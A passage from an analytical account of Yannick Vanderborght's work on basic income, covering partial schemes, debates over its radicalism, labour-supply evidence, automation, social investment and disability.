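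As one starting point, they suggest a basic income equal to half of what a couple receives in social assistance. Suppose that a couple gets €1,200 a month and a person living alone gets €900 (again invented figures). With a basic income of €600 each, the couple still gets €1,200, now unconditionally. The single person gets €600 unconditionally and can still claim €300 in social assistance. If she finds a part-time job that brings in €300 after tax, she no longer needs that assistance. They consider this affordable because rich countries already promise everyone roughly this minimum in some form. Governments could later raise the unconditional part and shrink the top-ups.

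José Noguera, who had edited the 2013 anthology with Vanderborght, would instead guarantee enough to live on from the start and save money by taking account of household income, as a negative income tax can. He thinks the main purpose is to relieve poverty. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that poverty statistics don't show how couples share their money or how much leisure, power and choice people have. They also want to keep the advantage of payment in advance.

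Van der Veen and Groot support a partial basic income but doubt that it can win a majority. They argue that it would keep much of the old bureaucracy, and that few voters would accept this in the hope of a full basic income that might never come. Vanderborght and Van Parijs answer that they can also ally with people who want only a partial basic income, such as the economist Robert Frank. This is sensible politics and fits Vanderborght's earlier search for a back door to basic income, but some of those allies would resist the next increase.

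Fleurbaey raises a more serious problem in his review. The advantages he values most depend on a basic income high enough to make social assistance for the poorest unnecessary. With a partial basic income, the single person in the example still has to claim €300, and may well fail to do so. The authors concede that the advantages shrink as the payment gets smaller. They point to early results from Finland, where people who received an unconditional €560 a month reported better concentration and more confidence about finding a job than a control group, even though 80% of the recipients still received conditional top-ups. These results are encouraging, but everyone in the trial was unemployed when it began.

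### How radical is the proposal?

In 2021 the French journal *Raisons politiques* devoted a set of articles to whether the book deserved to be called "a radical proposal". According to Marc-Antoine Sabaté (2023), in *Ambivalence d’une « alternative radicale »*, the editors found Van Parijs and Vanderborght evasive about the word and distinguished four ways a proposal can be radical: in its aims, its means, its results or its refusal to compromise. Vandamme (2021), in *Trois modèles de revenu de base*, argued that it makes little sense to be for or against basic income as such, because it is a tool, like taxation, that libertarians and socialists can use for opposite purposes. Laudine Grapperon criticised gradual strategies and defended radicalism in an article that Sabaté called very pertinent.

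Mathilde Duclos, one of the editors, wrote a feminist critique, which she summarises in *Le revenu universel jugé à l’aune de la solidarité radicale* (2020, backdated by the journal). She objects that the book is about an individual woman who gains autonomy from a regular sum of money, while capitalism and patriarchy stay as they are and are not blamed for her lack of autonomy. In her view, a radical proposal would identify the social arrangements that sustain sexist domination and try to overcome them.

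In *Le revenu de base inconditionnel*, their reply in the same issue, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2021) gave up much of the claim that their proposal is radical. They said it is not radical in its means, since they accept gradual progress and compromise, or in its scope, since for now it mainly concerns single countries and does not address global injustice, the worst kind. They called it "reasonably radical". They still considered the model itself radical, since it differs from social assistance, social insurance and regulation, and they said the same of the deep change it should bring to work.

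This largely settles the dispute with Grapperon, since Vanderborght and Van Parijs admit that they are gradualists and think gradualism is right. It does less to answer Duclos. A benefit can be unlike any other in the welfare state and still leave women with most of the unpaid care. The book's best argument against her is that a woman with her own income can bargain with her partner or leave. Duclos would probably reply that this helps the woman cope with an unfair arrangement without changing it. But if enough women can leave, the arrangement may have to change. Neither side has evidence on how much difference a modest payment would make.

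Sabaté continued the debate two years later. He is an associate of Vanderborght's research centre, where he presented a first version of his article, and he thanks Vanderborght for his comments. The article is about decommodification, the degree to which people can live without depending on the market. Van Parijs and Vanderborght say that a basic income both frees people from having to sell their labour and helps those without jobs to sell theirs. Sabaté credits them for admitting this, which campaigners on both sides usually don't.

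He objects that they consider only how individuals depend on the market, not who decides what the economy produces. When a state runs schools and hospitals, citizens decide together what to provide. A basic income leaves such decisions to millions of separate choices about what to buy and which jobs to take. The authors hope for an economy less devoted to growth, but nothing guarantees that people would use their freedom to work and consume less.

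Fleurbaey had made a similar complaint in 2017. He argued that a basic income strengthens what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit", the power to leave, but that the book neglects "voice", the power to take part in decisions, for instance through democracy at work. Van Parijs and Vanderborght have since welcomed proposals for stronger American unions with a say in economic policy, though only as a means to real freedom. Sabaté notes that they want to keep public services and that nobody has to choose between a basic income and economic democracy. His criticism therefore applies to basic income as a complete programme for changing the economy, which Van Parijs and Vanderborght have never claimed it is.

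## His writing on work, automation and the welfare state

Many people first heard of basic income as a response to automation, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght made some use of that interest. In its review of their book *Basic Income*, *Publishers Weekly* noted that their argument responds to accelerating automation, slower economic growth and shrinking ecological resources. In June 2017, a few months after the book came out, Vanderborght gave a talk in Berlin, *Basic income: a radical idea whose time has come?*, partly about the importance of a basic income as machines take over more tasks.

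Two years later, in their reply to critics, Van Parijs and Vanderborght wrote that their case for basic income was "emphatically not based" on the claim that robots would suddenly put tens of millions of people out of work. They were sceptical of that claim, though they admitted that it had done a lot to make basic income popular, especially in the United States.

Their own argument is that technical change and globalisation are widening the gap between what people at the top and bottom can earn before taxes and benefits. Social policy is still based on the assumption that most people will have a full-time job with a decent wage all their lives, so it works less and less well. This argument holds even if nobody runs out of work, because people whose skills have lost value may still find jobs, but worse ones. It doesn't by itself justify an unconditional income, because a government that worried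 only about low wages could subsidise low-paid workers and give nothing to people without jobs.

Van Parijs has since given technology a larger role. In *Pour éviter que l'IA ne crée de l'exclusion* (2026), a Le Monde interview about artificial intelligence, he recalled that technological unemployment had led him to basic income in the early 1980s, when he already doubted that growth could solve the problem on a finite planet. Now, he said, nobody seems to believe that growth will make up for the jobs that automation and AI destroy. He wants to combine a basic income with lifelong training, so that people can cut their hours or take a break to retrain before they lose their place in the labour market. The state would have to tax capital more, but capital moves easily and the big technology companies are concentrated in the United States. At most, he hopes that Americans will share some of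 the new wealth. People elsewhere would have no control over it, although AI affects them just as much.

Van Parijs gave that interview alone, so his answers shouldn't be attributed to Vanderborght. Vanderborght doesn't appear to have published anything specifically on AI. According to UCLouvain, his recent work includes a 2025 encyclopedia entry on basic income and a talk in Montreal the same year on whether the proposal has an uncertain future.

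### Two freedoms that pull in opposite directions

If a basic income led people to work much less, the revenue that funds it would shrink. In his 2019 essay on the surfers of Malibu, Vanderborght took this objection very seriously and argued that nobody can say how large the effect would be, because a basic income increases two freedoms.

Vanderborght argues that a basic income gives people the freedom to refuse a degrading or badly paid job and to accept a part-time or low-paid one that has something else to offer.

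Suppose a warehouse worker with an exhausting 38-hour job uses her basic income to cut her week to 19 hours. An unemployed man, who would previously have lost most of his benefit by taking a small job, now accepts 15 hours a week in a bicycle workshop. Together they work four hours a week less than before. With two such men for every warehouse worker, the total would rise by 11 hours. The net effect depends on how many people there are of each kind, which nobody knows.

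Vanderborght admitted that most of the available evidence suggests people would work less with a basic income. Nearly all the trials of a negative income tax in the United States and Canada between 1968 and 1980 found some fall in work, which was one of the main reasons American politicians dropped the idea after Senate hearings in 1978. In 2015 the Dutch Central Planning Office estimated that a basic income of €687 a month would reduce the supply of labour by 5.3% on average, or about two hours of a 38-hour week.

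He had doubts about the evidence from both trials and models. Trials are short and cover few people. Models rely on an elasticity, a measure of how much people change their hours when taxes change, which economists estimate from past tax reforms that barely resemble a basic income. Models can show how many hours particular groups of taxpayers might give up if their tax rates rose, which trials can't. But they don't show what people would do with the time, so an hour spent on a training course counts as a loss just as an hour spent surfing does.

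Even so, Vanderborght told supporters not to dismiss these results, and he recommended starting with a modest amount. That advice fits the uncertainty about the effect on work, since a mistake does less harm when the payment is low. He mentioned proposals of €500 a month for France and €600 for Belgium, well below the French poverty line of about €1,104. He also pointed out that a higher amount isn't always more generous. If the government paid for it by cutting benefits for the poorest, they could end up worse off than with a smaller payment financed by the rich.

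He finished the essay before the results of Finland's trial came out, and they were better than his summary of earlier trials would suggest. Ascott (2022) reports in *How Universal Income Programs Could Impact The Future Of Work* that people who received the money for two years worked no less than the control group. This is good news for supporters, but it addresses only half of Vanderborght's question. All the recipients were unemployed, so the trial mainly tested the freedom to say yes to a job. It couldn't show how many people with jobs would cut their hours or leave.

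*Le revenu universel, de Thomas Paine à Sam Altman* (Riché, 2026) describes a more recent American trial, in which Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, organised payments of $1,000 a month to 1,000 people for three years. That is $36,000 each, compared with about €13,400 over two years in Finland. Vanderborght's reservation still applies. People who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep a decent job, and a trial of this kind leaves out the higher taxes that would pay for a permanent scheme. It may therefore understate how much people would cut back on work.

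### A right to an income or a right to a job

Vanderborght's essay in *Le revenu universel peut-il répondre aux nouvelles mutations de l'emploi ?* (2019) is one side of a debate with Jean-Baptiste de Foucauld, a former head of France's national planning agency who has spent decades working with the unemployed. The think tank La Fabrique de l'industrie published the two texts together.

De Foucauld agrees that anyone in difficulty should get help with no questions asked, but he objects to making that permanent. Following the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, he thinks social ties depend on giving, receiving and giving back, and that a lifelong right to receive would break this cycle. He defines work as being paid to be useful to other people, who decide what is useful to them. The worker accepts a constraint in exchange for the freedom to spend the wage as he likes, and a basic income offers that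 freedom without the constraint. Its supporters are betting that people would do useful things anyway. De Foucauld thinks they might be right for a while, in a society that work has shaped, but not in the long run, so he too attaches little importance to short trials.

He also rejects the idea that work is running out, because wherever people have unmet needs there is potential work to organise. He thinks repairing the environment will require people to work more and consume less, at least during the transition. He would build on a French experiment, *Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée*, which creates jobs by matching an area's unmet needs with the abilities of its long-term unemployed. Subsidised contracts, with training and personal support, could then grow into something close to an enforceable right to a job.

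Benefits would still come with conditions, but these would depend on what society can offer and what the person can manage. In de Foucauld's view, a young person on benefits could even spend some time testing his talent for surfing. He would have no right to do so, but he could if he and his adviser agreed that it would help him plan his life.

De Foucauld's most concrete evidence is about France's minimum income. Around half of its 1.8 million recipients had not signed the contract that sets out their obligations, and the authorities very rarely struck anyone off. In practice these people already had something like an unconditional income, and from his experience he strongly doubted that they were happy with it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they would keep a basic income if they found work. But it suggests that removing the duty to look for a job won't by itself stop people feeling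 stigmatised.

In his reply, Vanderborght acknowledged that the duty to work is deeply rooted, and traced it back to the humanist Juan Luis Vives, who wrote in 1526 that no poor person fit for work should be allowed to stay idle. In 2000 a man on social assistance asked a Brussels labour court to excuse him from being available for work, because he wanted to "remain a free man". The court refused, quoting the Bible on the sweat of one's brow.

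Vanderborght thought de Foucauld was wrong about what people would do with a basic income. In his view, people also work to win esteem and feel useful, and they would still want both if they had a basic income. He expected that some would surf, but that many more would study, volunteer or look after relatives, and that most would have an ordinary job, perhaps part-time. He thought existing benefits discourage activity more than a basic income would, because their conditions and checks trap people.

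This is a good answer to the fear that millions would stop working next year. It is less convincing about the next generation, because the esteem people get from work may itself depend on a general expectation that everyone should do some. De Foucauld can't show that it does, and he mentions past societies in decline without naming any. His own plan also requires somebody to find a useful task for every long-term job seeker, a problem similar to the one Vanderborght had seen in Dutch plans for a participation income.

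### Doubts about a society without work

Some supporters of basic income want paid work to lose its central place in people's lives. Vanderborght ended his 2019 essay with some sympathy for this hope. In 2024 he gave two talks about it, one in Lausanne on the "promises and dead ends" of basic income and the post-work society, and one in Namur on whether the post-work argument is really convincing. UCLouvain lists only the titles of these talks, so his answer in Namur is not documented. But he published several doubts in *Liberté, autonomie et handicap* (2025), a chapter on disability that he first presented as a talk in March 2024.

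His main example is the French philosopher André Gorz. Gorz called work heteronomous if someone else decides its content and purpose, as in most jobs, and autonomous if people decide these for themselves. Some heteronomous work will always be necessary, but he wanted rising productivity to reduce it and leave people more time for activities of their own. Gorz did not accept basic income as a means to this until 1997. In 1994, as Riché recounts, he had warned that it could widen the gap between people with secure jobs and people left with informal, precarious activities.

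Vanderborght has two objections to Gorz's picture. The first is that jobs can be brutal but also give people recognition, self-esteem and a way to contribute. He quotes de Foucauld, his opponent in 2019, who had pointed out that women gained autonomy by entering the labour market. The second is that people differ greatly in how well they can use free time. Bertrand Russell imagined an artist who lived on a small guaranteed income and travelled freely on foot, and Vanderborght asks whether everyone can really become an artist. He adds that an economy that burns less fossil fuel may need more human labour, a point close to one de Foucauld had made.

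Vanderborght still supports basic income. He thinks the critics forget that people move back and forth between jobs and activities of their own. Even a modest basic income would make this easier, and neither philosophers nor officials would have to decide which activities belong in which category. So people who value employment and people who want to escape it can both support a basic income.

*Universal basic income and its ambivalent relationship with work*, a 2025 handbook chapter, distinguishes idealistic advocates, who ignore or reject the norm that people should work, from pragmatic ones, who adapt their arguments or the proposal to it. Vanderborght has taken both approaches. In 2019 he called the work ethic one view of the good life among others, while in 2025 he stressed how much jobs matter to most of the people who have them. The later position is easier to defend and doesn't depend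 on any forecast about automation, but it assumes there will be jobs to go back to. If AI destroyed a large share of them, a modest payment would leave many people stuck out of work.

### Social investment and labour market outsiders

Supporters of social investment often regard basic income as a rival. It pays cash, whereas they want services such as education and childcare, and some of its advocates present it as part of a future without work. Vanderborght debated the question with the French political scientist Bruno Palier at a November 2017 event in Berlin, *Basic income and the challenge of social investment*. *Basic Income and the Social Investment State* (2022), an article he wrote with Luke Martinelli of the University of Bath, concludes that the two approaches are "not necessarily incompatible".

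The freedom to say yes helps to explain why. A training course is of little use to a cashier who can't afford to work fewer hours while she takes it. A basic income would cover part of her lost wages, but she would still have little chance to retrain if there were no good course or no childcare. Van Parijs made the same connection in 2026 when he called for basic income and lifelong training together.

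In a country with nine million adults, raising a basic income by €10 a month costs almost €1.1 billion a year before any of it comes back in tax. A finance minister could spend that on nurseries instead. The two policies may well reinforce each other once both exist, but they still compete for money in every budget, which is probably a stronger reason for the rivalry than any difference of principle.

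In a 2023 chapter, *A pro-outsider policy?*, Vanderborght wrote about labour market dualisation, the division of workers into insiders and outsiders. Insiders have stable contracts and good social insurance, while outsiders move between temporary jobs, part-time work and unemployment, often with little insurance. According to the chapter's subtitle, a basic income "could contribute to tackling the causes and effects" of this division.

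A basic income might reduce the effects of the divide between labour-market insiders and outsiders. In an invented example, an insider who earned €2,500 a month loses her job and receives 60% of her wage, €1,500. An outsider gets nothing, because he has worked too little to qualify for unemployment benefit and can't claim social assistance while his partner has a job. The government then introduces a basic income of €600 a month that replaces the bottom part of other benefits. The insider still gets €1,500, but €600 of it is now unconditional, and the outsider gets €600. Almost all the gain goes to him, although the insider will help pay for it in tax when she finds another job.

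The causes are harder to address. If everyone had €600 to fall back on, employers might offer even more temporary and part-time jobs, but workers might also refuse such jobs until the terms improved.

### Equal payments and unequal needs

Everyone receives the same basic income, although some people have greater needs. Someone who gets €600 a month and has to spend €400 of it on care and equipment has €200 left. Most writers on basic income deal with this in a sentence. Guy Standing, for instance, would pay people with a medically recognised disability an extra benefit. In *Liberté, autonomie et handicap*, Vanderborght found this answer too hasty. It is sensible, but someone still has to decide who qualifies, so a person with a severe disability would still face the kind of assessment that a basic income should spare everyone else.

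Vanderborght found two opposite ways of linking disability and basic income in the small literature on the subject. Patrick Presse, a French special-needs educator, argued in 2013 that a society obsessed with productive work will always exclude people who can't do much of it, and that an income separate from employment would help change this. The legal philosopher José Luis Rey Pérez based a similar argument on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

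Others want to make it easier for disabled people to get ordinary jobs. The philosopher François Blais, a long-time specialist in basic income, had the chance to act on this view when he became Quebec's minister of employment. His 2017 plan created a "basic income" for tens of thousands of people with severe constraints on employment. Recipients can keep part of their earnings and hold on to their savings, and the amount depends less on whom they live with than under the old system. It isn't a basic income in the strict sense, because only people in this category can receive it. Quebec's office for disabled people still welcomed it, mainly because it would let recipients combine the benefit with wages.

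Vanderborght also cites a study for a Canadian women's legal fund, which shows that a disabled woman who leaves benefits for a part-time job may have to prove her disability again if her health gets worse and she has to stop. If her income continued whether or not she worked, she could try the job without that risk. The freedom to say yes makes a great difference in her case, and this is the best argument in the chapter.

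The chapter also contains his most serious doubts about cash. The sociologists Tom Malleson and David Calnitsky, who are sympathetic to basic income, argue that disabled people's main problem is an inaccessible society rather than a lack of money. A monthly payment doesn't make public places such as railway stations accessible. Standing replies to advocates of public services that cash lets people choose for themselves, and he cites a German scheme in which three-quarters of beneficiaries took money even though it was worth less than the free services offered.

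Vanderborght agrees that this gives disabled people more autonomy, but he asks who would cover the extra cost of doing without collective services, which are cheaper per person because many people share them. Relatives who provided the care would receive some money for it, perhaps for the first time. But they might replace properly employed care workers while having few social rights and depending on the goodwill of the person they look after.
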